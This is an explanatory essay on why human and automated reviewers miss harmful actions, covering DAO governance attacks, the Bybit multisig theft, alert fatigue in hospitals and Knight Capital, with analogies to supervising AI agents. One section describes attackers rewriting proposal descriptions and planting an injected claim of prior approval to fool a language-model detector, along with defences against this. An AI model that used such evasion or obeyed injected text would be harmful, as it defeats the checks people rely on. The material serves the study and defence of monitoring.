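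Members of Build Finance also defeated one takeover attempt and then faced another. On 9 February 2022, someone spotted the first proposal and urged people in the DAO's chat channel to vote no, which they did. The attacker moved the tokens to a different wallet and tried again the next day. This time nobody noticed, and the proposal passed.

At Compound in 2024, the attackers made three proposals and needed only one to pass, so their opponents had to turn out each time. Each proposal drew fewer opposing votes than the one before. Pahari and colleagues suggest that after two failures, members expected the third proposal to fail too and did not bother to vote. It passed by fewer than 50,000 votes, with some 680,000 in favour, about 82% of which arrived in the last 34 minutes.

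### Designs that depend on an objector

In an optimistic vote, a proposal passes unless enough token holders vote against it. Lido, which pools cryptocurrency for investors, and Frax, a stablecoin project, both use such votes. Members don't have to approve routine decisions, but a harmful proposal also passes if too few of them are paying attention. Pahari and colleagues explain that only trusted proposers should be able to start these votes, because an attacker could otherwise submit proposals until members tired of voting them down.

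Other designs need only one objector. CoW Protocol and SuperRare use oSnap, a system created by the UMA project, to carry out the results of off-chain votes. Anyone can report a result, and it takes effect unless someone challenges it. Both sides put up collateral, called a bond. Holders of UMA's token decide disputes, and the loser forfeits its bond. Optimistic rollups, which process transactions away from the main blockchain to save money, similarly post their results and give anyone a set period, often about a week, to prove an error.

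| Design | What it takes to stop a harmful action |
|---|---|
| Ordinary token vote | More votes than the attacker has |
| Optimistic vote | A set minimum of votes against |
| Bonded challenge | One challenger, whose objection the judges uphold |
| Veto holder | The named person or group |

A bonded challenge works well with a large crowd because one alert member can protect everyone else. Kleros, a project that settles disputes on the blockchain, faced an attack in December 2023 that would have taken 46 ether from its DAO. The attacker submitted the instructions through a custom contract, probably to avoid triggering notifications. Someone found the attack anyway and submitted a competing proposal, which Kleros's court chose over the attacker's, as Feichtinger and colleagues report.

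### Why checkers stop checking

A challenger needs a reason to keep checking during long periods when nothing is wrong. If challengers are paid only for catching fraud, effective checking makes fraud rare, and checking becomes unprofitable. When challengers then stop checking, fraud becomes attractive again. Blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

A simple inspection game shows where the process settles. One player submits a result, which may be honest or fraudulent, and another decides whether to check it. The numbers are invented.

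- Checking costs $100.
- A checker who catches a fraud receives $10,000.
- A fraud that nobody checks earns the cheat $80,000.
- A cheat who is caught loses a $20,000 bond.

If a share *f* of results are fraudulent, the checker expects to earn *f* × $10,000 from each check, which covers the $100 cost only if *f* is at least 1%. If fraud falls to one result in a thousand, a check earns $10 on average, for a net loss of $90, so a checker who cares only about money stops checking.

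Let *p* be the chance of a check. A cheat expects to gain (1 − *p*) × $80,000 − *p* × $20,000, which is zero when *p* is 0.8. Cheating is profitable if fewer than 80% of results are checked. At equilibrium, therefore, 1% of results are fraudulent and 80% are checked, so one result in 500 is a fraud that nobody catches. No stable outcome is free of fraud, because a checker who expected none would not check.

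A larger penalty can let more fraud go undetected. If the bond rises to $80,000 while the reward stays the same, cheating stops being profitable once half of the results are checked. Checkers still need a 1% fraud rate to cover their costs, so fraud is as common as before, but half of it now goes undetected instead of a fifth. If the checker instead receives half of the larger bond, or $40,000, the fraud rate falls to 0.25% and one result in 800 is an undetected fraud.

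Competition between checkers weakens the incentive to check. If ten equally fast people check every result and only the first to object is paid, each wins a tenth of the rewards, so fraud has to be ten times as common to cover their costs as it would for a lone checker. Adding potential challengers can therefore lead each one to check less, much as in the volunteer's dilemma.

A company with its own money in a system has a reason to check even if there is no reward. Cheaper checks also help, since checking pays at a fraud rate of 0.01% if software cuts the cost from $100 to $1. If people are paid to look whether or not they find anything, their incentive no longer depends on fraud. Anatoly Yakovenko, a co-founder of Solana, recommended this after the theft from Synthetify, where nobody had been watching. "Pay the council to pay attention!" he told Blockworks for *DAO on Solana loses $230K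 after ‘attack proposal’ goes unnoticed* (2023).

### Does it help to put someone in charge?

The best-known evidence for naming a responsible party comes from Pahari and colleagues, who examined ten attacks on DAOs. Five of the attacks failed, all at DAOs where a trusted party could block the proposal. Among the five that succeeded, they mention a veto holder only at Yuan Finance. They selected the ten from 28 incidents that Feichtinger and colleagues had collected. They judged that different governance rules would have prevented 16 of the incidents, then excluded six of those because they exploited bugs.

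If no trusted party had the power to stop the other four successful attacks, then five of the six attacks that a trusted party could stop failed, and all four of the rest succeeded. If the five failures had been spread at random among the ten attacks, all five would have fallen within that group of six only about once in 42 times.

The count is uncertain, however. Pahari and colleagues do not name all ten cases, and the fact that someone could veto a proposal does not show that a veto defeated it. In the Indexed Finance case, which is in the original collection, ordinary votes defeated the first attacker before the project had put a trusted group in charge. If one of the five failures was a case like this, a split at least as favourable to veto holders would arise by chance about one time in ten. DAOs that appoint a veto holder may also be better run in other ways.

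In September 2021, an attacker bought 4% of Yuan Finance's governance tokens and passed a proposal that handed over control of the protocol. The attacker then created new tokens and used them to drain about $280,000 from exchange pools. The project's original developers had full power to veto the proposal but did not. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, they later used the same power to thwart further attempts on the treasury. The developers evidently had a working veto and were willing to use it, so they probably failed to stop the first attack because they did not notice the proposal or did not understand it.

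In July 2022, an attacker submitted a malicious proposal to Yam Finance in a way that made it hard for members to notice, and initially gathered enough votes to reach the quorum, according to The Block's *Yam Finance thwarts governance attack aimed at hijacking its treasury* (2022). After someone alerted the team to suspicious activity, it cancelled the proposal, saving a treasury of $3.1 million. Because a named party was responsible, it was clear who should act, but the team still depended on a warning.

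### The objection that a veto concentrates power

Giving someone a veto over a DAO's votes creates the kind of central authority that people join DAOs partly to avoid. In 2021, the author of a takeover proposal at Venus promised supporters tokens worth $29 million, and a majority of the votes backed it. The developers then cancelled the proposal on their own authority, which saved the treasury but overruled the majority.

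A veto holder's interests can also conflict with the members'. A few days before the attack on Yam Finance, token holders voted to let people exchange their tokens for a share of the treasury, which would have paid $0.25 for a token trading at $0.11. The team called for a new vote. It may have had good reasons, but members could hardly regard it as a neutral guardian of the treasury. In the months that followed, they approved the exchange in a binding vote.

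In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) treat this as a drawback for a project even if nobody ever uses the power, because users know that someone could. They compare three ways to assign emergency powers: a fixed set of keyholders, a council with a limited mandate, and a vote of the whole membership. Keyholders can act fastest but have the most discretion. A full vote has the strongest claim to legitimacy but may come too late. Elem and Talmon focus mainly on hacks that are already under way, when minutes matter. A delay window of several days gives a DAO more time to respond, so it can use a larger and more accountable council.

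Projects can also limit the veto power. If the code lets a veto holder cancel proposals and do nothing else, they cannot take the treasury. Feichtinger and colleagues suggest a weaker veto that extends the vote instead of ending it, which gives other members time to respond and leaves the decision with them. This would help against a last-minute surge of votes, but not against an attacker who can outvote everyone else.

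Someone who can only cancel proposals can still block every one, including a proposal to remove them. SuperRare holds regular elections for the group that can refuse to carry out a proposal. It also checks candidates' identities, so members know whom to hold responsible, or prosecute, if the group abuses its position.

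## Can reviewers see what a pending action will do?

DAO members usually vote based on a proposal's description, but the DAO executes the proposal's payload, and a typical DAO has no mechanism to ensure that the two match. A member can notice a proposal, read the description carefully and still approve something harmful. Similarly, the plan an AI agent presents can differ from the individual commands it runs, and users treat the two differently.

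DSHR's Blog (2023) compares DAO members to Californians voting on a ballot proposition, who also work from a written description. DAO members can usually look up the payload as well, but few can interpret it. In October 2022, for example, Tribe DAO voted on selling some locked veBAL tokens for $1 million in stablecoins. The voting website showed a few short paragraphs beside more than 20 actions, each listed as a shortened address and a bare function name such as "changeProxyAdmin(..)" (Tally, *TIP-121c*, 2022). A programmer can tell from that name that a contract will get a new administrator, but not who it will be.

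Voters may not even be able to check their own votes. From April to August 2021, a bug on Tally recorded votes against proposals as votes in favour. Feichtinger and colleagues explain that nobody noticed for months because the website did not show the details of each transaction in a readable form. They found no evidence that the bug changed a result.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash mixes cryptocurrency from many users to obscure where it came from. In May 2023, an attacker submitted a proposal to its DAO that supposedly matched one the members had already approved. But the code had an extra function that let the attacker delete the code and replace it. After members approved the proposal, the attacker swapped in malicious code, which ran with the DAO's authority.

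The new code gave the attacker more than 1 million fake votes (Fortune, 2023), and with them complete control of the DAO (The Block, *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance*, 2023). The attacker also took tokens that members had locked up to vote, and sold many of them. Halborn's *Explained* puts the loss at about $2.17 million. Within days the attacker proposed undoing the damage, according to Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle*, and members regained control.

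Unlike Synthetify's members, these people voted while the window was open. They could have found the extra function by carefully comparing the proposal with the earlier one, but nobody could have read the malicious code during the vote because the attacker had not yet put it in place.

Replaceable code seems to be rare. In *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2024) checked about 120,000 contracts that DAO proposals called. Developers had deployed 140 of them with the instruction that makes replacement possible, but none of the 140 could delete itself. Another 1,172 had no published source code, so ordinary voters had no practical way to read them.

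Ronghui Gu, a co-founder of the security firm CertiK, told Fortune that outside audits would help prevent such takeovers, but that auditing every proposal would be expensive and slow down voting.

### Bybit

On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about 400,000 ether, worth some $1.4 billion. NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that the wallet holding the money could send a transaction only after three people had signed it. The theft would therefore have failed if the signers had done nothing. They signed because they thought they were approving a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets.

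The attackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and altered the web page where Bybit's staff approved transactions. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that the malicious code targeted only Bybit's wallets, which helped hide it from Safe's other customers. According to Blockworks, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said every signer had seen the correct address on the screen. The transaction they signed, however, gave the attackers control of the wallet. DL News reported that investigators from the security firm Sygnia found no intrusion into Bybit's own systems.

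Requiring several signatures protects against individual mistakes. If three signers each miss a bad transaction one time in ten, independently, all three miss it one time in 1,000. If they all rely on the same false information on screen, they are likely to miss it together, and the second and third signatures add almost no protection. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* concludes that multisignature wallets are not secure if attackers can deceive the signers. An extra signer helps much more if that person checks the transaction with separate software on a separate device.

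### How many descriptions explain the code?

Ma and colleagues also compared the descriptions of 25,051 proposals with their code and found that 22,515 (about 90%) lacked a complete and consistent explanation. Those descriptions were not necessarily deceptive, because a complete one had to mention every function the code would call and every detail, such as the recipient's address. The researchers' software made the comparison, and in tests about four in five of its reports of a missing function or detail were correct.

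The Aragon platform has a large effect on the result because it supplied 14,601 of the 16,497 proposals that did not describe their code at all. Another 2,651 proposals had a description but no code to describe. On Tally, which serves many of the larger DAOs, 977 of 3,953 proposals (about a quarter) were complete.

Incomplete descriptions are a problem even when the proposer is honest, because voters get used to them and stop treating a missing detail as a warning sign. The software flagged all 13 malicious proposals that Ma and colleagues collected from past attacks, but it also flagged most ordinary proposals, so this is weak evidence that it can detect attacks.

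### Running the code before it counts

A reviewer could learn more by running the payload on a copy of the blockchain and comparing the result with the description. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) presented a tool that does this in *Mind the Gap*, a paper at the computer security conference CCS. They judge that a mismatch between description and code played a central role in 26 of 33 documented attacks on DAOs, with losses of about $201 million. Most of that sum probably comes from the attack on Beanstalk, in which the attacker claimed to be donating to Ukraine.

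The tool works in four steps.

1. It uses the DAO's past transactions to work out its voting rules and to find addresses with voting power.
2. It copies the blockchain as it stood just after someone submitted the proposal. On the copy, it casts those addresses' votes in favour, moves the clock past the voting period and any timelock, and executes the payload.
3. It lists what the payload did, such as transferring money or changing an administrator, and leaves out steps that only read data.
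4. It has a language model look for a passage in the description that explains each action. If the action is risky, the passage must give an address, an amount or a named operation. The tool flags actions that have no such passage.

The tool uses only public data, so it can run during voting, and anyone can repeat the simulation. Tally sometimes shows a simulated result too, but that result comes from the proposer.

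A proposal at Pepe Cash shows the kind of mismatch between description and code that the tool can find. The description cited earlier discussions among members and said about 4 trillion tokens would go to a marketing wallet. The code instead sent 12.6 trillion to a wallet the attacker controlled, and voters approved the proposal. At Aggregated Finance, a proposal that took 90 ether had only the letter "a" as its description.

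Asking a model about each action separately catches many more mismatches than asking one general question. Cai and colleagues tested several methods on 144 proposals they had labelled by hand. GPT-4o found 47% of the mismatches when asked whether the code did anything malicious or hidden, 83% when it had to find supporting text for every action, and all of them when a stricter rule for risky actions was added. The action-by-action method also found more mismatches than the general question on each of the seven other models they tried. The largest gain was for Claude Fable 5, from 35% to 86%.

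The simulation worked for 332 of 358 active DAOs and for 9,098 of their 10,190 executed proposals (89.3%). Some simulations failed because they needed outside data, such as prices, that the copy lacked. A DAO that relied on the tool would have to send failed simulations to a human reviewer, since attackers could otherwise escape the check by writing code that the tool cannot run.

### What the accuracy figures mean for a reviewer

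Cai and colleagues report that, on average, the tool flags 98.3% of mismatched proposals (recall), and 81.7% of the proposals it flags have a mismatch (precision).

Both figures come from 3,864 proposals, of which experts had labelled 893 (23%) as mismatched. They imply that the tool found about 878 of these and wrongly flagged about 197 of the 2,971 accurate proposals, a false alarm rate of 6.6%.

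Precision depends heavily on how common mismatches are in the test set, so a tool can have high precision on a set full of mismatches even if it flags a large share of the accurate proposals. In the smaller test, 88 of the 144 proposals (61%) were mismatched. Precision was 79.3%, nearly the same as in the larger test, but the tool wrongly flagged 23 of the 56 accurate proposals, a false alarm rate of 41%.

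Malicious proposals are much rarer than either test set would suggest. If a share *m* of proposals is malicious, and the tool flags a share *r* of those and a share *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are malicious is

*rm* / (*rm* + *f*(1 − *m*))

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposals are malicious and that the tool catches nearly all of them.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are malicious |
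|---|---|---|
| 41%, as in the small test | 407 | 2% |
| 6.6%, as in the large test | 65 | 13% |
| 1.5% | 15 | 40% |

The lowest rate is roughly what the tool achieved when Cai and colleagues ran it on all 10,190 executed proposals. It flagged 671, of which their manual review confirmed a mismatch in 544 and left 127 unresolved. Even if all 127 were false alarms, they would be only about 1.5% of the accurate proposals that the tool could simulate. Cai and colleagues do not explain why this rate is so much lower than in the large test. Their appendix also breaks down the large test's 893 mismatches into malicious and careless proposals, but the counts it gives are from the run on executed proposals and add up to only 544. The tool's accuracy in everyday use is therefore uncertain.

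Most flags came from careless descriptions. Cai and colleagues classified 475 of the 544 confirmed mismatches as irresponsible and 69 as malicious, so about one flag in ten involved an attack. Without the tool, a reviewer would have to read about 148 proposals to find a malicious one. The model costs about eight cents per proposal, and the scan produced fewer than two flags per DAO. Cai and colleagues intend the tool to select proposals for people to examine, so it is only one part of a working delay.

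### When a mismatch is not an attack

The count of 69 malicious proposals is probably too high. Cai and colleagues say the 69 were previously unreported and that project teams or security firms confirmed nine. One of the nine came from Tribe DAO, which proposed selling 34,038 locked vlAURA tokens for 94,000 of the stablecoin DAI. The code changed a contract's administrator, which Cai and colleagues call an attempted takeover.

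However, changing the administrator appears to have been the agreed way to deliver the tokens. Weeks before, Graham (2022), in *[ARC] Purchase vlAURA from Tribe DAO*, had told a potential buyer that the sellers would hand them over by transferring this role. Cai and colleagues also list Tribe DAO's veBAL sale as malicious. Those tokens could not be transferred either, but ownership of the contract holding them could be, as another potential buyer explained in Olympus DAO's *OIP-115*.

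Another of the nine was an attempt to take 477 ether from Loot DAO. It was a real attack, but the security firm BlockSec had spotted it in January 2024 and publicised it within an hour, and the proposal failed.

In the Tribe DAO sales, a reviewer needed more than a good simulation to tell a sale from a takeover. Each action was described as a sale and carried out in code by changing the administrator. The reviewer also had to know how the seller would deliver the tokens and whether the new administrator was the buyer.

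The tool also does not flag a harmful action if the attacker describes it accurately. Such a proposal can still pass if few people read it or if the attacker holds enough votes.

### Descriptions written to pass the detector

The attacker writes the description and can include text meant to fool the model. Cai and colleagues give the example of a marketing proposal whose code secretly transfers ownership of a contract. The attacker adds a sentence saying that "certain management responsibilities" may be "adjusted as needed", and a lenient model accepts this as an explanation. The rule for risky actions rejects such vague wording, and it raised recall from 82.4% to 98.3% in the large test.

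Cai and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite 84 malicious descriptions to evade the tool, which also ran on GPT-4o. An attempt failed if the tool flagged it or if the new text revealed the recipient or the amount to a simulated voter. Attackers who knew the general method succeeded in about 20% of attempts, and those who had the exact instructions succeeded in about 30%. Adding rules based on successful evasions did not help. On unseen proposals, the original tool stopped 77.8% of attacks by the attacker with the exact instructions, and the version with extra rules stopped 66.7%.

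A real attacker can try many wordings in private and submit only one that passes. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success. Attempts to disguise the same action are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but the success rate per attempt still understates the risk.

An attacker can also address the model directly, for example by writing in the description that a security council has already approved the proposal. Without defences, one such message changed the verdict in up to 60% of cases. Marking the description as untrusted data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it reduced this to 4%.

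### Effects that depend on conditions at execution

The simulation starts from the blockchain's state just after submission, but the real payload may run days later. The amount it transfers may depend on a market price when it runs, and the effect of a call may depend on another contract's state. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the code alone does not fully determine what a proposal will do.

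A simulation during the Tornado Cash vote would have run the original code, not the malicious replacement. A separate check for replaceable code, like the one Ma and colleagues used, would have been more useful. They classify the proposal as one whose code could change, and recommend that websites for inspecting blockchains label contracts deployed this way.

A timelock gives reviewers more time to read a proposal, and it also lets them repeat the simulation shortly before execution, which would reveal changes made since the vote. This would help only if someone could still cancel the proposal. Even a late simulation can miss code that behaves differently under a condition that becomes true only when the payload runs. Reviewers have to read the code itself to find such a condition.

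## Why do reviewers stop reading frequent alerts?

A clear warning helps only if a reviewer reads it. Psychologists have found three separate reasons why people who check for rare problems miss them. Their attention declines during a long watch (the vigilance decrement), they overlook a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), and they rely on a machine's judgement instead of their own (automation bias). Some of the best measurements of ignored warnings come from hospitals, where software records how staff respond to each drug-safety alert.

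### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airmen watching radar screens for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the air force with his clock test. People watched a clock hand move in regular steps across a plain white background and reported whenever it jumped two steps at once, which it did occasionally (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

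People's accuracy fell by about 10% over the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies. In many later experiments, accuracy stopped falling within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the decline came in the first 15.

Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline in vigilance with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance, but urging people to pay attention had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research. In a 1958 experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also reduced the decline markedly. Managers will probably get more careful reviewing from breaks than from reminders to concentrate.

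Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may get worse at telling targets from other events, demand stronger evidence before they report one, or stop watching for a moment. A 2021 experiment found signs of all three. Klein and Feltmate note that when other researchers applied the same method to a larger data set, they found evidence of lapses in watching instead of evidence that people had become worse at telling targets from other events.

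When harmless events arrive faster, people detect fewer targets and their performance tends to fall more steeply over time, even if targets make up the same share of events.

All these experiments involve continuous monitoring, as when someone supervises an AI agent for an hour. A veto holder who checks a queue for ten minutes a day has little time to tire, so the vigilance decrement explains few of the failures in DAOs.

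### The prevalence effect

The prevalence effect depends on how often targets appear, and can affect someone who has just started searching. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

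Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that mammographers missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers when they saw them in a set where cancer was common. People can miss extremely rare targets even more often. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players searching for 78 kinds of illegal item in a game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

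Reviewers stop reading frequent alerts partly because people demand more evidence before they report a rare target. This can reduce their total mistakes. Suppose a reviewer feels some level of suspicion about each item and objects when it passes a threshold. Suspicion follows a bell curve for harmless items and another of the same width for harmful ones, whose average is three standard deviations higher. Of 1,000 items, 10 are harmful.

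| Threshold | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the two averages | 0.7 | 66 | 67 |
| Set to minimise total mistakes | 5.1 | 1.2 | 6.3 |

If half of the items were harmful, the midway threshold would produce the fewest mistakes. When only 1% are harmful, a reviewer can cut total mistakes by about 90% by raising the threshold, but will then miss half of the harmful items. The higher threshold is a good choice only if a false alarm is as bad as a miss. An organisation encourages reviewers to choose the higher threshold if it judges them by overall accuracy or complains about every needless delay.

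People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Researchers have tried to correct this by making searchers respond more slowly, recording them on video, and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, but people still missed rare targets more often than common ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of seven manipulations in which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare targets, and these bursts also increased false alarms.

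Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, got a similar benefit by adding known targets to the task. They asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls. In the ordinary condition, 10% of the displays contained a T. Half of the students also did a version that mixed 50 extra displays, each with a T and followed by feedback, with 250 ordinary ones. This raised the share of displays with a T to 25%. These students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

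A later experiment in the series used two kinds of target, and students improved mainly on the kind that appeared often in the extra displays. Planting one kind of bad item in a queue may therefore do little to help reviewers find another kind. The benefit came from making targets seem more common, and feedback alone did not explain it.

Feedback can even make the problem worse. When targets are rare, almost all feedback confirms that nothing was there. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people became more reluctant to report a target when they received feedback after every item. A reviewer who approves one action after another and sees nothing go wrong gets much the same feedback.

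The prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement may also have a common cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, gave 60 people 1,420 searches each and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. If mind wandering does cause these misses, breaks may help with rare targets too. But the evidence is people's own reports and a statistical model, since the researchers did not control whose mind wandered.

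### Automation bias

A person can be fully alert and still make a mistake by trusting a machine. Automation bias leads people to overlook problems the software did not flag, or to follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in a simulated flight task in 1999. Students with an automated aid missed more of the events it failed to report than students who monitored the instruments without one. Many also followed the aid's advice when their instruments showed that it was wrong.

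Relying on a machine that is usually right saves effort and is often sensible. It becomes dangerous when an organisation treats the person relying on the machine as a second, independent check, as the theft from Bybit showed.

### How often hospital staff override drug alerts

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may conflict with a patient's allergies, other medicines or medical condition. The doctor can usually override the alert. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites an older review in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. In Canadian hospital records for 2023, staff overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts they saw, according to *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*.

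Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, where people receive too much information to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, where people respond less and less to the same alert as they get used to it. The study used three and a half years of records from 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York City. The records contained about 1.3 million reminders of recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts.

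A clinician's patient load had no measurable effect on how likely they were to accept an alert. But the acceptance rate fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, so three more reminders would cut it to about a third of its former level (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

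The study found little sign of desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccines, and late in the season many patients had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders are too few to settle the question. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier trial in which the response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

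A lower acceptance rate also does not prove that people read less carefully. A doctor who has time to act on only one reminder per visit will accept a smaller share as the number rises, even if she reads them all. At the study's median of 3.2 reminders per visit, one more would reduce her acceptance rate by about a quarter, close to the 30% drop that Ancker and colleagues found.

A lower override rate after a hospital removes useless alerts doesn't necessarily mean that pharmacists are reading the remaining alerts more closely. In one study, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant warnings. If the pharmacists had overridden 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 of those 93, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without changing how they read any of them. They would still save the time they had spent on the other 50.

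### How many of the overrides are correct?

Overriding a useless alert is good practice. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 alerts matter and clinicians override 98%, accepting 20. The override rate is the same whether they accept exactly the 20 that matter or choose 20 at random and catch, on average, fewer than one that matters.

Many overrides are appropriate because the clinician has information that the software lacks. Ancker and colleagues could not practically judge more than a million alerts by hand, so their study cannot separate good overrides from bad ones. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most of the alerts it examined were correct as general statements about the drugs, but many were irrelevant to the particular patient, which may explain why so many overrides could be justified.

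Clinicians can apparently keep paying attention to specific alerts for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on alerts about certain painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process them. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%, with no clear trend between 2020 and 2024. They were selective, overriding 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken this type of painkiller before but only about 4% of the rest. A doctor may reasonably discount a warning about a drug that the patient has already tolerated, though past use does not prove that it is safe.

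Unnecessary alerts can do harm by making important ones harder to spot. In one study that Ancker and colleagues cite, experts reviewed how clinicians had responded to drug interaction warnings and judged which overrides were inappropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less critical alerts shown at the same time. This is better evidence of alert fatigue than a high override rate, which can include appropriate overrides.

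Timing affects attention too. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record. One staff member had opened a record for a specific purpose and did not consider the alert's subject a priority at that moment, though the alert might have been useful later.

### The UCSF overdose

KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) describes how Pablo Garcia, a teenage patient at a University of California, San Francisco hospital, received 38½ antibiotic pills instead of one. Robert Wachter, a physician at the university, reconstructed the error in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

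1. A doctor ordered a dose based on the patient's weight. A pharmacist asked her to enter it again so that it would match a standard pill.
2. She typed the correct number of milligrams, but the form was set to milligrams per kilogram. The software multiplied the number by the patient's weight.
3. The software displayed an overdose warning. She was used to seeing unimportant warnings and dismissed it.
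4. The pharmacist saw a warning as well. He approved the order, thinking it was the dose he had just asked for.
5. A robot packed the pills exactly as ordered.
6. The nurse thought the number was strange, but she scanned the barcode and the computer confirmed that the pills matched the order. She gave them to the patient.

The nurse later told Wachter that she had thought "what a good kid he is to take all of these pills", according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016). Hours after taking them, Garcia had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

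Doctors and pharmacists learn to ignore alerts because there are so many, according to a summary of the book's excerpts in *The Overdose*. This helps explain the third and fourth steps, though both people also had reason to be confident because they had just agreed on the right dose. The nurse's mistake was closer to automation bias, since she noticed something odd but took reassurance from the computer.

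The barcode system worked correctly but only compared the pills with the order. None of the later steps compared the order with what the doctor had meant to prescribe. Each person could assume that someone earlier had done so, and each approval made the dose look safer to the next person. Fewer trivial alerts might have helped the doctor and the pharmacist, but the nurse needed a check that did not depend on the faulty order.

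### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after its staff missed 97 emails pointing to a software fault. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, described the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

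In the days before, Knight had installed new trading code on its servers. A technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained an old program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change had disabled the part that stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order.

At about 8:01 a.m., an internal system began emailing a group of staff the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30, about one a minute, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

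Knight therefore had an accidental delay window of nearly an hour and a half, and the fault was visible throughout. The SEC found that Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and that staff generally did not review them on arrival. Because the order does not give the number of such emails staff received on a normal day, it is unclear whether they had learned to ignore them because earlier ones were unimportant, or whether reading them had never been anyone's job. In either case, sending the same message 97 times to the same group did not make up for having no one responsible for it.

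Anyone who read the emails would also have had to work out what they meant, because the error message named an old program but did not indicate the coming losses. When trading began, senior staff saw in a monitoring tool that the firm had a large and growing position, but the tool sent no automated alerts and did not display the firm's limits. Staff could not quickly tell where the position came from, and they then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

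The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses by including the emails in its system monitoring or by having a second person check the installation. The second person's check would have caught the mistake without anyone having to interpret a cryptic message under time pressure.

### Which remedy fits which cause

Rotating staff is the natural remedy for the vigilance decrement. According to Noyes's history of the subject, Mackworth found that shorter working periods and breaks improved performance. But the rotation has to be frequent. If most of the decline comes in the first half hour, reviewers who change every four hours will be less vigilant for most of each shift.

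When reviewers are overloaded, systems should show them fewer alerts, starting with repeats. In the New York records, about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Clinicians who had overridden the first drug alert overrode 99.9% of its repeats. Repeats use up attention and almost never change a decision. A permission prompt for a command that the user has already approved many times probably has the same problem.

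The remedy for the prevalence effect is to make targets more frequent, and there are two ways to do this. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 pending actions are harmful. An organisation could plant 100 harmless items that look harmful, which would raise the share of targets to 10% but give reviewers 1,100 items to read. Or a program could automatically clear 900 of the harmless actions, which would also raise the share to 10% and leave reviewers only 100 items.

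The second option takes fewer resources, but it helps only if the program rarely clears a harmful action. Suppose there are 10 harmful actions, and reviewers miss 30% of them when 1% of the actions they review are harmful, but 15% when about 10% are. Without the program, reviewers catch 7. If the program raises the share to about 10% without clearing any harmful actions, they catch 8.5 on average. If it wrongly clears two, they catch 85% of the remaining eight, or 6.8, which is slightly fewer than without the program.

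*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting known cases did not make screening more sensitive than having two people read each image. The extra time reviewers spend on planted cases may sometimes be better spent on a second reading.

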